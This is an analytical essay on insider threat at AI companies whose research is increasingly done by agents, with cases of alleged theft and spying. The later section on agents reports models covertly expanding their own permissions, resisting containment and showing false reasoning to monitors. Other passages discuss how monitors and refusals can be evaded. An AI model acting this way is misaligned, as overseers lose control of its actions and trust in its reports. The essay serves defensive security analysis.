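# Insider threat and access restriction in AI companies that automate their research

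## Who has access inside an AI company, and what automation changes

Insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access to an organisation's assets will use that access to cause harm. Governments and businesses have worked on this problem for decades, calling it personnel security. It also concerns the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because anyone who copies the files containing a model's weights has the whole model. These companies are also automating their work. At Anthropic, AI systems now write most of the code and carry out a growing share of the research, and the people still involved spend more of their time giving instructions and approving results.

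### Kinds of insider

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The organisation first trusts someone with access to its data, infrastructure, intellectual property or reputation. That person then exploits the access, or intends to, in a way that could do harm. An employee who has copied a file intending to sell it therefore fits the definition even before the sale.

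Under this wording, a loyal employee is not an insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies and their regulators, instead describes insider threats as coming from employees or contractors with privileged access who might misuse, steal or tamper with a model. This usage is more practical for a company, which cannot tell when it grants access who will later betray it. Everyone with access is then an insider, and "insider threat" refers to the betrayal.

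Martin and Mercer place insiders on several scales, two of which produce the usual distinction between malicious, coerced and careless people. Intentionality is how far the person knows that the act is illicit and potentially harmful. External influence is how far someone outside manipulates, directs or coerces the person. A malicious insider acts on purpose, perhaps out of a grievance or an ideology, or for a foreign government. A coerced insider also knows what they are doing, but does it because an outsider has leverage over them. A careless insider, whom Martin and Mercer call "unwitting", causes harm without meaning to, for instance by typing a password into a fraudulent login page. Because these are scales, many people would fall between the three types. An engineer might give a friendly stranger a few harmless documents, then a less harmless one, and only later find out who the stranger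 works for.

According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became active after they joined, and fewer arrived with a hostile plan. Known cases are a skewed sample because capable insiders hide what they do, and the best of them may never be discovered. Organisations tend to be reassured when they find no cases.

Unlike an outside attacker, an insider has legitimate access, understands the organisation and its security, and may have authority over other people. Access also tends to accumulate because staff who change roles often keep their old permissions, which security specialists call privilege creep. The insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state.

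### What staff can reach

An AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. In a study of how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained that weights are so valuable because they are the product of all the expensive inputs, namely compute (chips and running time), training data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, its structure before training, which an expert might work out from the weights. The thief could then use the model without any company monitoring or usage limits.

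Many employees run the model every day, but few need to read or copy the files that contain its weights. Those few are likely to be the engineers who run the training and serving systems. RAND noted that many more people need the details of the architecture, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers making the model run efficiently. The architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company without copying any files.

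Tampering with training code and data is a greater concern than leaks. Much of the data comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the company doesn't have exclusive access to it. The people who prepare the data and maintain the code can change both, and Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could poison the data or corrupt the code used to train the next generation of models. Such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect.

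Most research staff at an AI company run experiments, so they have access to compute. If someone also has a model they can run, their compute allocation determines how much work that model can do.

Staff also use new models for weeks or months before any release. GPT-4 was in internal use for about six months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks, from 24 February 2026 until the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Some employees work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public products. Safety testers have good reason to use these versions, because they can't see how much a model could help with dangerous requests if it refuses them. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators, in confidence, roughly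 how many people can query an internal model, train it further, reach its weights, and use the unfiltered versions, with a separate count for each.

The last group of assets is plans, unpublished results and knowledge of the company's own defences. Managers need the plans, researchers need the results that bear on their work, and security staff need to know the defences. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company values such knowledge. Anthropic had invited METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to look at internal data. It then redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of Anthropic's own researchers work with that information.

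### How far research automation has gone

Research automation means that AI systems do the coding, experiments and analysis that staff used to do. Companies give much of this work to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on a person's instructions. Anthropic, whose models are called Claude, has published detailed figures on this automation, but they may not apply to its competitors.

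Scientific American reported that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into Anthropic's systems before early 2025. By June 2026 the share was above 80%, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news service, cites the company's filing for its stock market listing, which puts the share at more than 90% in September 2026. The filing also says that code output per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. The two multiples may not measure the same thing, so they do not establish how much output grew over the summer.

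Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, presents an index that grades research and development work, including work beyond coding, by how much of it AI performs. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, written for a Chinese financial site, reports the August results. Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task under a person's high-level instructions and supervision. More than 90% of the work was graded "AI collaborates" or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time.

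These are a company's measurements of itself, made while it prepared to sell shares. METR provides a partial outside check, based on eleven weeks with internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with some 80% of the acceleration tentatively credited to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The large increase in code has therefore come with a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. The volume of code still matters for access, because somebody has to direct all that work and somebody has to approve it.

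### From doing the work to approving it

A few years ago, a researcher who wanted to test a change to a training method would have written the code, started the run, dealt with the failures and analysed the output. A colleague would probably have read the code before it joined the shared codebase. Where AI leads the work, the researcher describes the experiment, and agents do everything from writing the code to drafting the analysis. The researcher then reads the results and decides what to take forward. AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in this way. In most of the rest, people and agents still share the work more evenly.

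Reading code now takes longer than writing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the whole. This tempts companies to review less, and Delaney and colleagues ask them to disclose how much AI-written code enters production systems without a human having read it.

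To automate research, agents also need their own access to codebases, training infrastructure and compute. They use it on behalf of whoever instructs them, so one person's decisions have wider effects than they used to. Companies do monitor the agents. According to 杨, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 agent decisions in August, or over 20,000 out of more than a billion. The figure does not distinguish an agent's own errors from instructions that an employee should never have given.

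### Models that exist only inside the companies

Until recently, internal access mostly meant getting a model a few months before the public did. That may be ending. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have made public, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Others think the problems can be fixed.

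The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but in the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. There is also public evidence of such models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

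Apart from safety concerns, companies may hesitate to sell a model that speeds up AI research because their competitors would use it too, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out in April. When companies hold back their strongest models, a person who wants to use them has few options. Selected partners may get access, but even METR, an invited evaluator, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Outside hackers could try to steal a model, though Delaney and colleagues think this is probably at least as hard as stealing a public model's weights. The main remaining route is an employee's access, which the employee could use personally or someone else could gain through bribery, threats or a stolen password.

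### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted defences into levels by the strongest attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The scale has since become a common reference for how well a company protects its models.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
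|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

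RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2 while warning that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company can follow good industry practice throughout and remain exposed to its own staff. SL3 measures include reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights. These measures also help against outsiders who pose as employees.

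The table makes attackers look more separate than they are. A state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired, and RAND lists all of these among the ways to steal a model. An employee backed by an intelligence service is harder to defend against than a disgruntled one. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic says that ASL-3, a standard on the company's own scale, cannot defend against "sophisticated insiders". RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

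RAND also designed the scale around the theft or copying of weights. It does not cover an employee who uses an ordinary work account to do harm with an unreleased model, or one who secretly corrupts the training of the next model.

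## Why each person's trustworthiness matters more

An employee who wanted to corrupt the training of a company's next model used to need other people, because colleagues maintained the data pipeline, scheduled the training run, and reviewed code before it went into the shared codebase. Any of them could notice that something was wrong and refuse to help, or tell a manager. When AI agents do that work, fewer people can notice or refuse, so the company relies more on each employee's honesty.

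### The help that large projects needed

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that power stays somewhat spread out because even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, all of whom can withhold their labour. AI workers loyal to one person would end that dependence. The report applies the same reasoning to AI companies, where a chief executive could have AI staff build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without any human employee knowing.

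Anthropic accepts this argument in its January 2026 document on how Claude should behave. The document calls the need for cooperation "a natural check" on people who try to seize power illegitimately, and warns that AI could remove it. Both texts are mostly about coups, and Forethought was writing about AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. An insider at an AI company can do serious damage with much less capable AI, so losing this check should start to matter there sooner.

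Suppose each colleague who sees part of a harmful project has a 20% chance of noticing and speaking up. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten colleagues speaks up is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With two colleagues it is 36%, and with none it is zero. Real colleagues influence each other, and a persuasive boss might reassure all ten at once, so 89% is probably too high. But even weaker protection from colleagues is worth having, and it arises without anyone having to design it.

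Colleagues knew what each other were working on largely because they asked each other for help. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's automation, one employee describes the old way of working as a "gift economy of small favors". Asking somebody to help get a script running created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the colleague who would have helped no longer learns what the other person is doing.

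AI also lets people with authority do technical work themselves. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Managers who adopted the tools produced about 86% more code changes than before, while the gain for engineers ranged from 27% to 42% depending on seniority, probably because managers who had written little code could now contribute. This is useful to the company, but it also lets a manager do technical work without asking engineers who would have refused.

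Each person can also direct a growing amount of work through AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. Anthropic expects that 100-person companies will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000 people, because each employee will sit on top of "a pyramid of agents". The change is partial so far, because people still take part in most of the work.

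### Goals and approvals

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the human part of AI development into direction, execution, review and authorisation, and defines "handoff" as the process of delegating these to AI until people do none of them. Execution has been delegated the most, which leaves people choosing goals and approving results, and they have too little time to approve carefully.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment dropped from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved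 roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Reviewers also rely on AI to understand the changes they approve. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review of it. Depending on the question, 13% to 23% let AI write review comments autonomously.

He and colleagues looked for a drop in code quality and didn't find one. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. So for ordinary mistakes, the company may have lost little by moving review to machines. But these measures only pick up problems that somebody noticed fairly soon, and a competent saboteur would try to avoid early detection. The company also sells customer-support software,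 so few people would have had a reason to sabotage it.

### A simple model of expected loss

The effect on risk is easier to see with a formula:

expected loss = number of people with access × chance that one betrays trust × harm one can do

The table shows this calculation with invented numbers. One unit of harm is the amount a single insider could do before automation, and the chance of betrayal covers a fixed period, such as a year.

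| People with access | Chance each betrays trust | Harm one can do | Chance of at least one betrayal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 86% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 40 | 4.9% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 86% | 80 |

If each of 2,000 people has an independent 0.1% chance of betraying the company, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Cutting access to 50 people reduces that to 4.9%. But if agents allow each of the 50 to do 40 times as much harm, the expected loss is the same as before. A company that automates without restricting access is in the bottom row of the table.

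The total expected loss is the same for 2,000 people before automation and 50 people after it, but each person's share rises from 0.001 to 0.04 units. Halving the chance that one employee turns bad therefore saves 0.02 units instead of 0.0005, or 40 times as much. That improvement is also easier to pay for, since the money that bought a light check on each of 2,000 people can buy a very thorough one on each of 50.

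Losses from the large group are frequent and small, while the small group causes none about 95% of the time and otherwise the company loses at least 40 units at once. If the company could survive many small betrayals but not a big one, the small group is worse despite having the same average loss. Years without an incident would also be weak evidence that the company had chosen its 50 people well.

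Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insider threats into means, motive and opportunity, which map fairly well onto the formula. Motive determines the chance of betrayal, while means and opportunity determine how many people could do harm and how much harm they could do. They note that an internal model adds little to an insider's means if it is hardly better than public models. By the same reasoning, the harm term should grow as the gap between internal and public models widens.

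The figures of 86% and 4.9% assume that people turn bad independently of each other, which could easily be wrong. If a hated management decision leads several people to turn bad together, the chance of at least one betrayal is lower than the table shows, but betrayals come in groups, and insiders who cooperate can approve each other's actions. The expected loss stays the same, because averages add whether or not the events are independent.

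Shrinking the group can also change how likely each member is to betray the company. An intelligence service that would have spread its recruiting over 2,000 employees can concentrate on 50. If that raises the chance to 0.5% each, the expected loss is 50 × 0.005 × 40, or 10 units, five times what it was with 2,000 people before automation. Better vetting of a small group lowers the chance, and nobody has good data on which effect is larger.

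The other doubtful assumption is that harm grows in proportion to the work a person directs. This is mostly untrue for theft of model weights, because a thief gets the whole model however many agents they directed. Restricting access therefore brings nearly the full reduction in the table's second row. Sabotage and misuse take labour, so their harm does grow with automation, perhaps faster than proportionally. For example, a project that needs 30 people's work becomes feasible for one person once automation lets them do the work of 40.

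The number of people with access is also easy to underestimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms used Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. If each had a 0.1% chance of being a bad insider, we would expect about 50 bad insiders among them. Each could do much less damage than an engineer with access to the training code, which is a reason to run the formula separately for each kind of access.

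### Trust as a scarce resource

Martin and Mercer call trust "the universal currency of personnel security". They define it as the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations of someone else's behaviour, and trustworthiness as having the characteristics that justify that trust. A company can decide to trust 50 more people in an afternoon, but it can't make them trustworthy that quickly.

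Companies can't test people the way they test software. Drawing on a career as an FBI special agent, Kelly (2025) explains in *Control & Computer Security* that attacking a computer system is a good way to find its weaknesses, but doing the same to employees raises legal and ethical problems, including entrapment. Employers mostly have to watch how people behave over time.

Watching employees is a slow way to establish trust because good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose that 0.1% of staff are bad insiders and that a bad insider has a 10% chance each year of doing something that gets noticed. After five clean years, the chance that a given employee is a bad insider has fallen only to about 0.06%, since most bad insiders would also have had five clean years. A single confirmed theft, however, is enough to show that an employee is a bad insider. It may also cast doubt on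 everyone who vouched for the thief, so a company can lose trust much faster than it built it.

The supply of people is limited too. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, writes from the perspective of a task force that wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. According to Thiergart, US security clearances take too long for the industry, and a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens, including some whom companies can't replace. These estimates are informal, but the constraint is plausible, because a company needs people who are both trustworthy and good at frontier research and can't wait years to find out whether they are.

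Until AI companies have technical safeguards that can stop sophisticated insiders, they rely on the people with access not to attack. They also rely on trust to work quickly. Thiergart argues that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A company that lets its researchers read each other's work avoids that loss but accepts the risk that one of them will misuse what they read.

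Technical controls can also substitute for trust in staff. Thiergart wants them to compensate for a workforce that the government can't clear in time. Trust can replace such controls only to a limited extent. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate insider threats, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

### AI reviewers in place of colleagues

If agents have replaced the colleagues who used to notice suspicious behavior, other agents might watch for it instead. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* proposed that an AI read every command an employee types, block the most suspicious ones and alert another person. For some tasks, the employee would lose the dangerous permission and ask an AI system administrator to act instead. Human colleagues never had time to check everything, so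 these measures could make a company safer than it was before automation.

The essay noted that companies had no plans to do this. They have since moved in that direction, mainly because they worry about the models themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Since employees do more and more of their work through such models, monitoring the agents will also reveal much of what employees ask them to do.

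It is unclear how well a monitor would catch a determined insider. Anthropic estimated that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. Unlike the engineers who wrote those bugs, a malicious insider would be trying to avoid detection, and could practise at home on public models. Redwood Research counters that practising against the company's own monitor is dangerous, because one failed attempt can get the insider fired. But it was still "very unsure" how much these methods would reduce overall risk, and its essay assumed that the monitoring models were trustworthy.

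AI review will probably replace much of what colleagues did to catch misuse, especially crude misuse. It won't remove the need for trusted people, because somebody must decide what the AI monitor flags, receive its alerts and be able to switch it off. Those people can do more harm than almost anyone else in the company.

### Models that refuse

Agents might also refuse harmful orders, as some human colleagues would have. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. Forethought recommends rules that would have AI systems doing research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) discusses earlier work that argued more broadly that a digitalised workplace should not take away the ability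 to disobey.

There is some evidence that models can do this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents playing engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage of training that the researchers tested. They were less reliable about telling anyone, which matters because an insider who is refused but not reported is free to try again. Reporting fell during training. It later recovered in the doctored-report scenario but not in two others, one about a cyberattack and one about taking control from a human committee.

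Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about going beyond refusal because Claude often lacks context, can't always check what it hears, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke it into acting. These reasons are sensible, but the same limits could let an insider get help. Someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks may never give any agent enough information to object. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could contribute to a catastrophe unknowingly.

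Insiders may also have access to models that don't refuse, such as helpful-only versions, and Anthropic has some specialised models that its document doesn't fully cover. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. Even with the safeguards in place, a thousand copies of one model protect much less than a thousand colleagues, because the copies tend to judge alike. In the earlier calculation, there was an 89% chance that at least one of ten colleagues would object, because each might see the matter differently. An insider who finds wording that one copy accepts can probably use it on the rest.

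### Character and circumstances

An employee's trustworthiness can change, so a company can't rely on sorting people once into safe and unsafe. Martin and Mercer found that most known insiders turned after joining, so many of them might have passed an honest and competent check on the day they arrived. Debt, threats against a relative or a grievance against the employer could change what a person is willing to do.

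This objection is largely right, and it affects how to interpret the chance of betrayal in the formula. That chance depends on both the person and their situation, which the company partly controls. The risk also accumulates over time. If the chance is 0.1% per person per year, the chance of at least one betrayal among 50 people is 4.9% in one year but about 22% over five. For this reason, Kelly recommends continued monitoring after vetting.

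An employee who directs hundreds of AI agents can do more harm by betraying the company than they could when they directed none, whether the betrayal comes from their character or from a bad year in their life. If circumstances matter more than character, the company should put less effort into predicting who will betray it and more into noticing when employees are in trouble and treating them decently.

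### The agents as the larger danger

A company that concentrates on its employees could miss the greater threat from the AI agents they command. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats misaligned models, whose goals deviate from what people intended, as insiders. In research settings, models have covertly expanded their own permissions and shown other behaviours that would make an insider more dangerous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says that the first real incidents of limited loss of control over AI happened in 2026, that all of them began with models in internal use, and that they involved every leading company.

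The people closest to the strongest models are also worried. Mills reports that, according to employees and others familiar with the debates, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a false version of it. Anthropic's own assessment is milder. According to The Next Web, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

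On this evidence, the agents may well be the larger danger, and the expected-loss model does not show otherwise. Human trustworthiness would still matter, because people decide what agents may touch, read the warnings about them and can stop them. An employee who hides a warning or approves a dangerous run for personal gain also disables a defence against the agents. The objection is stronger when applied to spending. Vetting works only on people, but tight permissions and limits on compute restrain both untrustworthy employees and misaligned agents. A company that is unsure which to fear more therefore has reason to pay for those restrictions first.

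## What insiders can do and what they have done

An insider at an AI company can steal its models or research secrets, spy on its decisions, sabotage its work, secretly change how its models behave, or use its strongest models for private purposes. The table lists the access each kind of harm requires and some ways a company might discover it.

| Harm | Access it needs | How it might come to light |
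|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Permission to read the weight files, or control of a system that can | A very large transfer of data |
| Theft of research secrets | Ordinary access to documents, code and colleagues | Unusual copying, or the thief's next job |
| Spying on decisions | Entry to the building, or sight of calendars and messages | Somebody finds a device, or plans turn up outside the company |
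| Sabotage of training or safety research | The ability to change code, data, running experiments or tests | Unexplained failures, or a colleague who repeats the work |
| Hidden changes to a model's behaviour | Influence over training data, late-stage training or a model's standing instructions | Targeted testing, or odd behaviour in public |
| Private use of internal models | An account and enough compute | Usage logs |

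Some insiders would combine several of these actions. For example, a person who wants to corrupt an important training run may first have to spy on colleagues to learn when it starts.

### Theft of weights and research secrets

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Moving that much data out of a company is easy to notice if anyone is watching the network. Research secrets are easier to take out, since an idea that makes training much more efficient may fit on one page.

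Automation makes secrets easier to gather. A thief used to have to know where to look and then read whatever they found, but an agent with the same permissions can search thousands of documents and summarise the valuable ones. It also becomes less suspicious when someone's account opens hundreds of files outside their own project, because an agent might do that during routine work. However, the company also gets a log of what the person asked the agent to do, which is often better evidence of intent than a list of opened files.

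The best-documented theft took place at Google, before such agents were common. In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges of trade-secret theft against Linwei Ding, a software engineer. The department alleged that Ding had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. The files described the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights.

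They eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which Ding had uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023, or about three a day. Google noticed only in December 2023, about 19 months after he started, when he uploaded more files during a stay in China. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. Colleagues are a poor check on an insider if they do him favours without asking why. According to the indictment, another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made him appear to be at work while he was in China.

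Ding's trial opened in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning company rules for employees into criminal law. One of the lawyers told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". The jury convicted him later that month on seven counts of economic espionage, which is trade-secret theft meant to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of ordinary trade-secret theft. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each of the others.

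Insiders can also steal information by photographing screens. In a separate case about processor technology, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses a couple of photographing hundreds of computer screens over several months. They allegedly took about 24 of the pictures on the night before a trip to Iran in December 2023. Software that looks for suspicious uploads can't detect a phone pointed at a screen, so tighter network controls may push a determined insider towards such methods. However, taking photographs is slow and useless for copying model weights.

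AI companies have also accused each other of profiting from theft by staff who changed jobs. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that several departing employees had taken trade secrets with them. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because xAI had alleged almost nothing about what OpenAI had done. xAI revised its complaint, and the judge dismissed it again in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, and the judge did not let xAI revise the complaint again.

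Neither ruling cleared the former employees, and the first left open the possibility that the evidence pointed to theft by them. The case ended before xAI had to show that anyone had used its secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, expects whether a secret was used to be one of the hardest questions in such lawsuits. If a rival adopts a stolen training method, its model may improve only somewhat, and the improvement could have many other causes.

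Apple's dispute with OpenAI concerns hardware, where copying is easier to recognise. AInauten's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* summarises a court filing in which Apple claims that a former iPhone engineer downloaded a confidential circuit schematic and used it in his work at OpenAI. Apple also claims that OpenAI is destroying evidence. These are one side's accusations in a bitter lawsuit. Together with the xAI case, they suggest that companies worry a great deal about people who leave, but they provide little evidence of how often those people steal.

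### Spying on decisions: the OpenAI recording device

Spying on a company's decisions requires less technical access than any other harm in the table. Someone who can walk around the building may be able to learn what the company plans to release, whom it is negotiating with and how far ahead it believes it is. Searching recorded conversations used to mean listening to hours of audio. AI tools can now transcribe and sort the recordings with almost no human effort.

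According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. The company determined that it had been installed about two days earlier. On 9 October, authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He was not authorized to enter the room or join its meetings, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

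*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. The room had no camera when the recording device was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan nearby on several days in September. After finding the device, OpenAI cooperated with the FBI, and by 5 October the room had a camera. That day it filmed him looking behind the television. (Some later reports say this footage shows him planting the device, but staff had found it five days earlier.) Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board next to his wallet and identification.

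Prosecutors say that Alfozan used two AI tools. In late September, a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom they have not charged, received requests for help building and improving an audio recorder. About six weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. An employee organising a meeting might ask the same questions, so it isn't clear that a monitor should have flagged them. They became useful evidence once investigators had a suspect. When Gioino's article appeared, OpenAI had not said whether anyone had noticed his questions before the device was found.

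According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI says its models helped it understand a listening device found in its conference room and trace it to an employee, whom it then fired. The company had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

It was unclear at first what the recorder had captured, because investigators could not recover or decrypt any of the files on its memory card. Prosecutors have since said that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. They also say that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026), and that he uploaded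 files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). If all this is true, OpenAI caught the device within two days but missed the larger effort it was part of.

The alleged Saudi contacts have mattered mainly in the argument over bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family when Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk in October. Alfozan and the royal had exchanged messages about AI projects in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly agreed.

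He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors allege that his wife and infant son left that month on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, an offer the judge called problematic.

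These contacts are consistent with spying, but also with a government hoping to lure a skilled citizen home and then helping him when he got into trouble. By late November, Tse had doubts about the spying explanation. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion that says prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over.

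On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and required him to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay half of the bond and that three long-term friends guaranteed the rest. On 25 November, the government asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the hearing date. Alfozan's lawyer says he has complied with every condition.

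Alfozan faces a single charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is not charged with espionage or theft, so a conviction would not establish that he worked for Saudi Arabia.

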